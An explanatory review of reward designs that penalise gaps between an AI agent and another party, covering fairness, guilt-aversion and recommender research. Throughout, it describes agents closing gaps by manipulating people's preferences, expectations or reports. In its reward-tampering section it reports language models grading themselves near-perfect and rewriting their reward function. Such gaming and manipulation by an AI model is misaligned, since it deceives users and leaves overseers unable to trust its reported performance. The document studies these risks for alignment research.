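# How an agent rewarded for closing a gap with another party can do so by changing that party

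## Rewards that penalise a gap with another party, and the two ways to close it

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the program so that it earns higher rewards more often. The reward usually measures progress on a task, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. Designers who want the program to take account of another party often subtract a penalty for a gap. The gap may be between how well the program fares and how well the other party fares, between what the other party expected and what it got, or between what the other party wants and what the program does.

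A program can narrow any of these gaps by doing more for the other party. It can also narrow them by changing the other party so that it needs less, expects less, wants something easier to provide, or simply reports that all is well. The score rises either way, so the score alone does not show which happened.

### Agents, policies and horizons

In this literature, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell counts humans, robots, corporations and thermostats as agents, and adds that the word does not imply acting on anyone's behalf. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its reward is the number it receives at each step.

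A Markov decision process puts these pieces together. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there.) The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

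R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{H−1}

where H is the horizon, the number of steps whose reward counts. With H = 1 the agent learns only from what an action brings in at once. With H = 100, an action that costs something now and pays a little at every later step may be worth taking.

This definition does not distinguish people from the rest of the world. The state includes a user's mood, tastes and expectations as well as the position of a chair, and the transition function covers how the user responds to the agent's actions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a recommender that maximises long-run reward has to model, at least implicitly, how its users' preferences change, because those changes are part of its environment.

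### A reward with two moving parts

A gap reward has the form

R = −dist(x, y)

where x is a quantity on the agent's side, y depends on the state of the other party, and dist is some measure of distance, for instance the squared difference. The best possible reward is zero, at x = y. The formula does not fix which of the two has to move.

For an outcome gap, x is how the agent fares and y is how the other party fares. For an expectation gap, x is what the other party receives and y is what it expected. For a goal gap, x is what the agent does and y is what the other party wants. In each case, *service* means closing the gap by giving the other party more of what it already wanted or needed, and *influence* means closing it by changing what the other party wants, expects, believes or reports.

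Influence in this sense need not be harmful; teachers, for example, influence their students. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) calls influence on another's actions "manipulation" only if it leaves the target worse off, and "cooperation" if it leaves the target better off. Measuring influence also requires a baseline, because people change anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare how the person changes with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing.

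*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives a small working example of an other-regarding reward, in a simulation modelled on experiments where capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can reach food and either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which cannot reach any. Each has a "drive", which grows as its energy moves away from a desired level (in the larger environments it is the squared distance). At each step, the Possessor is rewarded for the fall in a combined drive, which is its own drive plus half the Partner's. The Possessor learned to pass food when trained on this reward, but rarely did so when trained on its own drive alone.

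In one version, the Possessor could not observe the Partner's energy directly. It saw only an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the Partner's internal state, and it learned to read that expression by practising on its own. The Possessor therefore had to estimate the gap from the expression. Because the network and the desired energy level never changed, it could improve the expression only by changing the Partner's internal state. If it had also been able to alter the expression directly, the same reward would have reinforced doing so.

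When the other party is a person, the report is a rating, a click or an answer to a question, and it is a much less reliable measure of what lies behind it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the probabilities are identical. The paper concludes that asking for a preference already influences it. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites a 2012 study in which experimenters secretly altered the preferences that participants had recorded, and participants often shifted their views to match the false record. So a report can improve because the person got more, because the person now wants less, or because something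 changed the report and nothing else.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real system. A person wants 10 units of something, say ten hours of help a week. The agent supplies x hours and also lowers the want by d hours, so the remaining gap is g = 10 − d − x. Both activities cost the agent effort, and it minimises

(10 − d − x)² + a·x² + b·d²

where a sets the cost of service and b the cost of influence. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives a·x = g, or x = g/a. The same step for d gives d = g/b. Putting both back into the definition of g yields

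g · (1 + 1/a + 1/b) = 10

and the total penalty works out at exactly 10·g. With a = 1 throughout:

| Influence | Service x | Influence d | Remaining gap g | Shortfall from the original want, 10 − x | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| impossible | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| b = 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 33.3 |
| b = 0.1 | 0.83 | 8.33 | 0.83 | 9.17 | 8.3 |

The person gets less help in each successive row, though helping takes the agent the same effort in all three. An hour of help closes the gap as much as reducing the person's want by an hour, so the agent divides its effort according to which is easier (x/d = b/a) and helps less as influence gets easier. The measured gap falls from 5 to 0.83, while the distance between the help given and what the person originally asked for rises from 5 to 9.17. Anyone who watches only the gap or the penalty sees steady improvement. Ashton and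 Franklin describe the same problem for adaptive systems generally, where it becomes impossible to know whether the system serves its users very well or has altered them until its service looks good.

When service is instead the easier option, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the agent supplies 9.0 hours and persuades the other party to want only 0.9 fewer hours.

The horizon matters as much as the penalty weights. Suppose the agent is penalised for influence only once, the lowered want stays low, and the same weekly penalty then applies for H weeks. Dividing the total by H gives an effective weight on influence of b/H. An agent with b = 1 and a horizon of ten weeks therefore behaves like the one in the bottom row, supplying 0.83 hours a week, even though its weights on influence and service are equal. A longer horizon can also discourage influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait,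 which raises engagement today but erodes trust later, so it increases the total reward only over a short horizon.

The example assumes that the agent can lower the want, knows how well its method works and has found the best mix of influence and supplied hours, and that the person neither notices nor resists. Because the penalty on influence is quadratic, the first small amount adds almost nothing to the total, so the agent always uses some. A fixed penalty for using any influence could change that. At b = 0.1, if it were above 41.7 (the difference between 50 and 8.3), the agent would do better to leave the person alone and supply five hours. The formula also omits what the person loses by wanting less, since b measures only the agent's effort.

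### Early statements of the worry

In the example, the quantity that the agent minimises includes the want. If the designer replaces 10 − d with 10, lowering the want earns nothing, and the agent goes back to five hours of service and no influence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) made this point more generally in *User maximization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. If an AI is told to maximise the probability that it carries out its user's instructions, and those instructions are a variable inside the formula rather than a constant outside it, the AI has also been told to get easier instructions. In a companion entry, *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues more broadly that whenever an advanced AI's goals involve steps that pass through its programmers or users, it has by default an incentive to optimise those people as well.

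Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* brought the idea to a wide audience, using social media as its example. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but Russell argued that it does better by changing them: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He described this as already happening and linked it to political extremism. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted the principle but asked whether there is evidence that recommender systems are changing what people want today. The reader argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that the gain from doing so would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them things they already like. Another participant noted that extreme content also attracts clicks in the short term, so training might produce the same algorithm even if nobody's views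 changed. This is a fair objection to inferring intent from outcomes, but it doesn't remove the incentive to change people's preferences.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They add that the same can happen wherever people's feedback is the training signal, since a system can improve the feedback by making people easier to satisfy.

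### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a tool for finding, before training, where an agent could close the gap by changing the other party. The tool is a causal influence diagram, which draws a decision problem with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximises, circles for everything else, and arrows for causal effects. (Arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.) An agent can have a control incentive over a variable only if a path of arrows runs from a decision through that variable to a diamond. In other words, the agent must be able to affect the variable, and affecting it must change the agent's reward.

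Their example is a system that chooses posts to get clicks. Posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so the diagram permits a control incentive over those later opinions. The user's initial opinions also affect clicks, and the system would benefit if it could set them, but there is no control incentive over them because no arrow runs to them from its decision. The definition also excludes side effects. If the best policy happens to change someone's opinions but those opinions have no path to the reward, there is no control incentive over them, even though the person has changed just as much.

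In the ten-hour example, the agent's choice of d affects the want, the want affects the gap, and the gap affects the penalty. Cutting any of these links removes the incentive. The last link was missing in some of the food-sharing simulations. The Possessor could always feed its Partner, and in one condition it could also observe the Partner's energy, but it hardly ever passed food as long as that energy did not enter its own reward. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same with a different controller that plans ahead by predicting its own internal state. Access to the partner's condition did not change the agent's behaviour until the partner's distress fed into the agent's own regulation. The same link gives an agent a reason to help the other party and a reason to influence it, so a designer who removes the link to prevent influence also removes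 the reason to help.

Diagrams show which variables can affect which, but not by how much, so they cannot be used to rank one incentive against another. The diagram is the same for b = 1 and b = 0.1, even though the person gets four times as much help when b = 1.

### Changing the person and editing the score

An agent might also manipulate the reward number directly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it, from tampering with the information that reaches it. They illustrate the first kind with a grid of tiles on which an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two of the tiles control how much a rock and a diamond are worth. To collect the most reward, the agent steps on these tiles until a rock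 and a diamond are each worth +1, then delivers both.

Language models do something similar when the opportunity is simple enough. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to answer questions and grade their own answers. ("Wireheading" means seizing control of one's own reward signal.) When the self-assigned grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B on a summarising task soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure supplied the reward, quality reached about 0.20. Models whose self-assigned grades did not affect their reward were also overconfident, but much less so. More elaborate tampering was rarer in a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)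 reviews. After training on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, models rewrote their own reward function in under one percent of runs in settings they had not trained on, and later training against such behaviour did not remove it.

No other party changes in any of these cases. When an agent closes a gap by influencing a person, the formula stays as the designer wrote it and the computer evaluates it correctly, but the person has changed. Researchers disagree about whether that difference is fundamental. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that if social media algorithms stir up users' emotions to collect likes, they already tamper with their reward process. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that the reward function in such systems is an explicit rule from clicks to numbers, which remains intact. They treat the user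 as part of the environment, so they class what they call user tampering as tampering with the transitions between states.

The dispute is partly about classification, and reports from people are hard to classify because a report is both something a person does and an input to the reward. But the choice has practical consequences, and Kasirzadeh and Evans have the stronger argument about those. A designer can put the reward program on a machine that the agent cannot reach, but cannot put users out of reach when the system exists to serve them.

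### From incentive to behaviour

A system trained on a reward that favours influence will not necessarily exert any. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that in their method a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path that is present shows only that an incentive may exist. Even a real incentive may have no effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* calls an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does it.

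Krueger and colleagues built a small test to show the difference. A learner forecasts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the most accurate forecast is zero for both. But a forecast above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent, which reduces only the present error, did not lead the learner to exploit this effect. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. With some settings, the learners now exploited the effect heavily. The measure of success had not changed, but the outer loop compared learners after the effect had improved their scores, so it selected those that exploited it.

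The learner doesn't need to understand or intend any of this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the general mechanism, in which training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes its selection. If wearing a user down raises the score, and the system happens to do it often enough, training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. The same mechanism can also teach an agent to pursue something other than what the reward was for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing agent that was rewarded for getting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

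What a system can see also affects its behaviour. Che (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that models that had learned to follow a visible payoff returned to safe behaviour once the payoff was hidden, across model sizes and families. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) goes further, treating the question as one of measurement and arguing that an incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect on its behaviour, however it is described.

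Showing that a system has acted on an incentive to influence therefore requires a comparison. Kasirzadeh and Evans define one for recommenders. They compare the policy that training produced with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users later prefer. If the two policies ever make different choices in the same situation, the system is exploiting its power over the user. A researcher can simulate both cases. With real users, recommendations do affect preferences, so the researcher needs a model of how people change without the system's influence to construct the other case.

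## Outcome gaps: rewards for fairness and shared wellbeing

In simulations of outcome gaps, researchers know how well each agent does and can run the same game with and without the social part of the reward. Much of this work uses a formula economists devised to describe how people divide money.

### The inequity-aversion formula

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes whether they are behind or ahead. For two people, with x as a person's own payoff and y as the other's, the person's utility (how much the outcome is worth to them) is

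U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The α term applies when the person is behind and is usually called envy. The β term applies when the person is ahead and is called guilt, here meaning guilt about being better off rather than about disappointing someone's expectations. With more than two players, the formula averages each penalty over the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They put no upper limit on α but keep β below 1, since at β = 1 a person would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

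Suppose α = 1, the person has 4 and the other has 10. The person's utility is 4 − 6 = −2. If the other's payoff drops to 4, the person's utility rises to 4, although the person still has only 4. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that an envious person who is behind will even give up one dollar if doing so costs the other at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 at α = 1 and $1.25 at α = 4.

People behave this way in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Accepting a share s below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), so a responder with α = 1 should reject any offer below a third. Real responders often reject low offers, which a purely selfish person would not do.

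An agent can close an outcome gap by lowering the other party's payoff. This is neither service nor influence in the sense used so far, because the other party is worse off but wants, expects and reports the same as before.

Now suppose β = 0.6, the person has 10 and the other has 4. Utility is 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4. Giving the other 3 leaves both with 7 and raises utility to 7. The gain is small because each unit given away lowers the person's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which adds back 1.2. If the person could instead make the other's payoff read as 10, utility would be 10. Falsifying the reading would still beat the honest transfer if doing so lowered utility by less than 3. This option did not arise in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt set out to explain, because everyone knew how the payoffs worked, but an artificial agent has to get y from some source and may be able to falsify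 it.

### Inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) turns the formula into a reward for reinforcement learners. Because agents collect rewards at different times, the paper replaces each payoff with a running total in which older rewards count for less, and lets every agent see everyone's total.

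Groups of five agents played two games on a grid. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each apple is worth 1. In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam. The agent that fires it loses 1 and the target loses 50.

Agents trained only on their own reward did badly in both games. Guilt solved this problem in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents regularly cleaned up waste and the group earned a large total. The quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead was to help the others by cleaning, which produces apples for them. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but it worked better than guilt in Harvest, where one envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples growing. That agent fined others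 that harvested too much, and the fines used up a great deal of the group's reward. In both games, the benefit of the social penalty disappeared when the researchers delayed it.

In Harvest, the group gained when an agent fined those who were ahead, because they had got ahead by over-harvesting and the fines made that less attractive. A smaller game in the same paper lacks that justification. Two players sit in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer player has a button that removes all the apples the richer one has not yet collected. Pressing it brings the poorer player nothing, and the richer player has done nothing except start with more. Selfish agents didn't press the button, but envious agents did. In the reverse game, a richer player could add apples to the poorer player's room without losing anything, and guilty agents did so more often than selfish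 ones.

The button is an example of what the debate about fair algorithms calls *levelling down*, which means reducing a disparity by taking from the better-off group without giving anything to the worse-off one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) rejects levelling down unless one values equality above everything else or can point to indirect benefits. The button had no indirect benefit, unlike the fines in Harvest, which kept the apples growing.

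The agents in Hughes and colleagues' games always saw correct totals. The games therefore tested closing the gap by serving the other party or pulling it down, but the gain from a false reading of the totals is only inferred from the formula.

### When the players are unequal

All five agents in those games had the same abilities and earned the same for an apple, so a large lead was a reasonably good sign that an agent had taken too much or left the cleaning to others. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) built versions in which agents differ in abilities or earnings. In one version of Harvest, five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5, so a gap opens even when all ten behave identically. The beam in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps.

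With the inequity-aversion reward, the penalty for being behind was so heavy that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried a reward based on social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target, in this case equality. The two types of agent then fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. The researchers conclude that the low earners were targeting the high earners, because removing a high earner narrows the gap.

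They make three corrections. The main one rescales each agent's running total to its position between the lowest and highest totals that agent has reached. They illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If only raw years are compared, that prisoner can appear unfairly treated even after betraying a partner who stayed silent. After rescaling, both prisoners face the same choices with the same scores. The second correction gives a larger social weight to agents with more power over the environment. The third lets agents estimate how others are doing from those they can see and pass the estimates on, so no agent needs to see every total. With these changes, the high earners no longer spent more time out of the game than the low earners.

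The rescaling may also let a guilty agent close the gap by holding down another agent's total, so that a small total gets a high score, though Demir and colleagues did not test for this. Suppose the other agent's total has ranged from 0 to 10 and is now 4, which gives a rescaled score of 0.4. If the guilty agent had kept that total from ever rising above 5, the same 4 would score 0.8, and the guilty agent would have less reason to help.

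### Tying one agent's state to its partner's

The reward in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing study does not depend on a comparison between agents. The Possessor's combined drive rises whenever its Partner's drive rises, so the Possessor never gains by making the Partner worse off. Yoshida and Man ran four conditions: no link between the agents, observation of the Partner's energy, coupling to it, and both observation and coupling.

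The simplest environment shows how coupling produces sharing. Energy is either High or Low. Without food, High turns to Low with probability 0.1 at each step, and Low stays Low. The drive is about 0.05 in the High state and 3.00 in the Low state. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Passing food lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94, and half of that, 1.47, counts for the Possessor. Because the Possessor doesn't eat, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming Low itself, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Looking one step ahead, the Possessor therefore benefits from passing, and would at any coupling weight above 0.1. At a weight of zero, passing only raises the Possessor's expected drive, even if it can see that the Partner is hungry.

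The simulations fit this calculation. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food. With coupling alone, it passed food often and indiscriminately, since it couldn't tell when the Partner was hungry. With both coupling and observation, it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

An agent rewarded for relieving the Partner's hunger gains nothing by causing that hunger first, because the reward depends on the change in the Partner's drive. The penalty for raising the drive is as large as the reward for bringing it back down, and the reward comes later, when it counts for slightly less.

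In further simulations, the Possessor relied on its Partner's outward expressions, described earlier, which it could decode because the same fixed network produces both agents' expressions. In a larger environment, where the Possessor had to carry food to its Partner, pairs with observation, coupling and a trained decoder survived for an average of 2,812 steps. The average fell to 1,182 steps with an untrained decoder and to about 340 without coupling. Coupling to a badly misread state therefore kept the pair alive longer than no coupling. The researchers did not expect this result and leave it for further study.

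Yoshida and Man did not test the failure already mentioned, in which the Possessor alters the Partner's expression, much as an assistant might collect false reports of satisfaction. They also did not test the following failures, which are inferences from their design. The Possessor would misread a Partner whose expressions worked differently from its own. A Partner that could choose its expression could exaggerate its hunger to get more food. The ten-hour example could also recur, with a bodily need in place of a want. If the Possessor could lower the Partner's desired energy level to its actual level, the drive would fall to zero while the Partner stayed just as short of energy.

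*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a similar method for fairness rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same predictor to what the others observe and do, so it doesn't need access to their rewards. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that relied on these estimates produced more than agents that knew the true rewards, and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. But if the agents value different things, the predictor estimates what the observer would have earned in the other's place, which may have little to do with how the other fares.

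During training, the method also treats the estimates as fixed numbers when computing the social reward, so that reward cannot directly train the predictor to rate others as better off than they are. An agent can still change its estimate by changing what it sees the others do.

### Predicting a partner and caring about it

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate prediction from concern explicitly. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. In this model, apart from a bonus for learning about the partner, that amounts to maximising an expected payoff. One part of the agent predicts the partner's next move. A separate number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's payoff counts, so that the agent values an outcome at

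(1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · partner's payoff

Two agents play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a partner that cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so cooperating is better when λ is above 0.4. Against a partner that defects, cooperating is better when λ is above 0.2. In the simulations, pairs with equal λ cooperated in about half the rounds at λ = 0.4 and in more than 80% at λ = 0.5.

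Better prediction did not make up for a lack of concern. Pairs that modelled each other but had λ = 0 never settled into cooperation, while pairs that modelled each other in the same way but had λ = 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. This matches the food-sharing result, although the two kinds of agent are quite different.

Unconditional concern for a partner is easy to exploit. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. It earned nothing, while the partner earned 5 per round. Hughes and colleagues found a related weakness in their guilty agents, which sustained cooperation only when most of the group was also guilty.

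Prediction helps an agent influence its partner. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with modest concern (λ = 0.3) with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. When the agent planned two rounds ahead instead of one, its cooperation rose from 47% to 95%, because it now took into account how its move would change the partner's next one. Both sides benefited, but the researchers warn that an agent with little concern could use the same ability to manipulate its partner.

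In this model, agents read their partner's welfare from a payoff table that no action can change. The model therefore shows what makes an agent act for another's benefit, but not whether the agent would tamper with the measure of that benefit.

### Rewarding the other's welfare directly

If comparison causes the trouble with envy, a designer can reward the other party's welfare without comparing it to anything. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses the simplest version, in which utility is an agent's own payoff plus a non-negative multiple of the other party's. The table applies this formula to the earlier numbers, with a multiple of 0.6.

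| Situation | Own payoff | Other's payoff, as measured | Inequity aversion (α = 1, β = 0.6) | Own + 0.6 × other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 4 | 10 | −2 | 10 |
| Other pulled down | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Ahead | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| Real transfer of 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11.2 |
| Reading falsified to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Reading falsified to 100 | 10 | 100 | −80 | 70 |

Pulling the other down now lowers the agent's reward by 3.6 instead of raising it by 6. In a 2006 handbook chapter, Fehr and Schmidt object that altruism of this kind cannot explain why people in experiments pay to hurt others. This flaw in describing people is an advantage for a designer choosing a reward, because an agent with such altruism would not give up its own payoff just to harm the other party.

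The direct reward also has drawbacks, since at a multiple below 1 the agent will not make a one-for-one transfer, even to someone much worse off. The same chapter describes a compromise by Charness and Rabin that adds extra weight to the payoff of whoever has least. Because everyone's payoff still counts positively, it never rewards the agent for lowering anyone's payoff.

False readings are a more serious problem. Under inequity aversion, the agent benefits most from falsifying the reading of the other's welfare to exactly 10, which closes the gap. If the reading is any higher, the agent appears to be behind and the envy term applies. The direct reward has no such ceiling, so it keeps increasing as the agent exaggerates the other's welfare.

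*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes rewarding language models directly for kindness, defined as a motivation to maximise another's reward. Since the model cannot observe that reward, Hewson assumes that the other party wants what the model wants and would act as the model would. In training, the model answers a message and then writes the reply it expects from the person. It swaps the names so that the predicted reply appears as its own, and learns from the score that reply would earn. Hewson gives an algorithm but no experiments, and acknowledges that people will often want different things than the model does. The method also does not account for third parties, whom a person's request could harm.

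Another difficulty, which Hewson does not discuss, is that the same model writes both its own answer and the person's imagined reply. Training that raises the reply's score can teach the model to give better answers or to imagine people who are easier to please. Mohamed and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem by holding their estimates fixed. Hewson suggests learning what the person wants with a part of the model largely separate from the part that controls its behaviour, which should also help here. But that part would learn from what the person says and does, both of which the model can change by talking to them.

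## Expectation gaps: rewards for not disappointing others

People often keep appointments, tip waiters or return favours because someone is counting on them to. Economists call this dislike of letting others down "guilt aversion" and model it as a penalty on the gap between what the other party expected and what it received. It differs from the "guilt" in the inequity-aversion formula, which ignores expectations.

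### The guilt-aversion formula

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, give the standard version. In simplified form, if a player ends up with x while the other party expected e and received y, the player's utility is

U = x − θ · max(0, e − y)

where θ measures how much the player minds letting the other party down. Exceeding the expectation earns nothing. In the full definition, e is the payoff that the other party expected before play started, and the player answers only for the part of the shortfall that a different choice could have avoided.

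Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide, the other party expects 5, and θ = 1.5. If the agent gives 5, it keeps 5 and pays no penalty, so its utility is 5. If it gives 1, it keeps 9 but falls short by 4, so its utility is 9 − 1.5 × 4 = 3. The agent therefore gives 5. But if it first persuades the other party to expect only 1, it can give 1 without penalty, and its utility is 9. The other party isn't disappointed, even though it gets 4 units less.

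Making the agent care more about disappointing the other party doesn't remove its incentive to lower that party's expectation. Whenever θ is above 1, the agent loses more by withholding an expected unit than it gains by keeping it, so it gives exactly what the other party expects and ends up with 10 − e. Lowering the expectation by one unit then gains the agent one unit, whether θ is 1.5 or 15, and the agent would sacrifice up to 4 units to lower it from 5 to 1. If θ is below 1, the agent gives nothing and ends up with 10 − θe, so it still gains from lowering e.

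The timing rule in the full definition blocks some of this. If the persuasion happens during play, e stays at 5 and the agent that gives 1 gets 3, as before. But the rule doesn't cover what the agent says before play starts.

Low expectations can also sustain themselves without any persuasion. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show this for games without chance in which everyone moves at once. If selfish players would settle on a fixed set of choices, guilt-averse players can settle on it too, because people who expect selfishness are not disappointed by it. Players who are guilt-averse enough can also settle on outcomes that are good for everyone, so what they do depends heavily on what they first expected of each other.

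Because only shortfalls count, the penalty can also favour a safe option that pays less on average. In one of their examples, Ann can give Bob either $5 for certain or a gamble that pays him $12 or nothing with equal probability. Bob expects her to choose the gamble, which pays $6 on average. The gamble falls short of that by $6 half the time, for an average shortfall of $3, while the safe option always falls short by $1. Ann has no money of her own at stake, so if she is at all guilt-averse, she picks the $5.

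The same paper defines a second motive, guilt from blame, which depends on how much the other party thinks the player meant to let it down. For example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob can each steal it. Suppose θ = 1.5 and Bob does not steal. If Ann minds Cleo's loss, stealing is worth 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1 to her, so she leaves the money alone. If she minds only the blame, and Cleo would suspect her and Bob equally, the penalty halves and stealing is worth 0.5. An agent that minds only blame can therefore reduce its penalty by hiding what it did, even though Cleo still loses $2.

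### Learning agents that estimate what others expect

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) built the formula into the reward of learning agents. They tested the agents in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In one version, each gets 40 if both hunt the stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

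Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. It uses these estimates to calculate the payoff its partner expects. If the partner receives less than that, the agent's reward falls by θ times the difference.

The penalty secures cooperation only if the agent thinks its partner expects enough. If the partner hunts the stag, the agent does best to join in anyway. If the partner hunts hares, the agent gives up 20 by going for the stag, so the guilt penalty for hunting hares must exceed 20. When the agent thinks its partner expects 25, hunting hares leaves the partner 5 short, and θ must be above 4. If it thinks the partner expects 21, θ must be above 20. If it thinks the partner expects 20 or less, no value of θ is high enough.

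In this game, with θ at 200, agents that kept revising their estimate of the partner's expectations learned to cooperate more than guilt-averse agents that never revised theirs. The difference was largest when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the hunt on a small grid, where agents had to move onto the stag's square at the same time to catch it. Selfish agents that started near the hares soon learned to catch hares alone. Guilt-averse agents that started in the same position learned to hunt the stag, and did so faster than inequity-averse agents.

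These agents may be able to escape the penalty because of how they revise their estimates, though the researchers did not test this. After each round, an agent shifts its estimate of what its partner expects towards what the agent itself just did, and only then computes its guilt. If the latest round has a weight of 0.5, one defection halves the probability of cooperation that the agent thinks its partner expects. Further defections push the expected payoff towards 20 or below, where hunting hares together is no longer penalized.

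A partner that has seen ten defections probably does expect less, so it is reasonable to revise the estimate. But the agent caused that change, and its behaviour then counts as less of a disappointment when the reward is calculated. Battigalli and Dufwenberg avoid this by using the expectation from before play. In repeated games, a designer also has to decide whether play starts afresh each round.

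### Whether people act on others' expectations

The best-known human evidence comes from *Promises & Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), in which pairs of students played a trust game. Player A could opt out, which gave each player $5, or stay in. If A stayed in, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which gave B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12. In some sessions, B could first send A a written message.

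The share of Bs who chose to roll was 44% without messages and 67% with them. Including sessions in which opting out paid $7, 79% of Bs who had promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. Bs who rolled also thought that As expected more of them. In the $5 sessions with messages from B, they guessed on average that As expected 73% of Bs to roll, while the other Bs guessed 45%.

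This fits guilt aversion, but B's decision could instead be shaping B's belief about what A expects. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so a B who has already decided to roll may think that A expects it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out.

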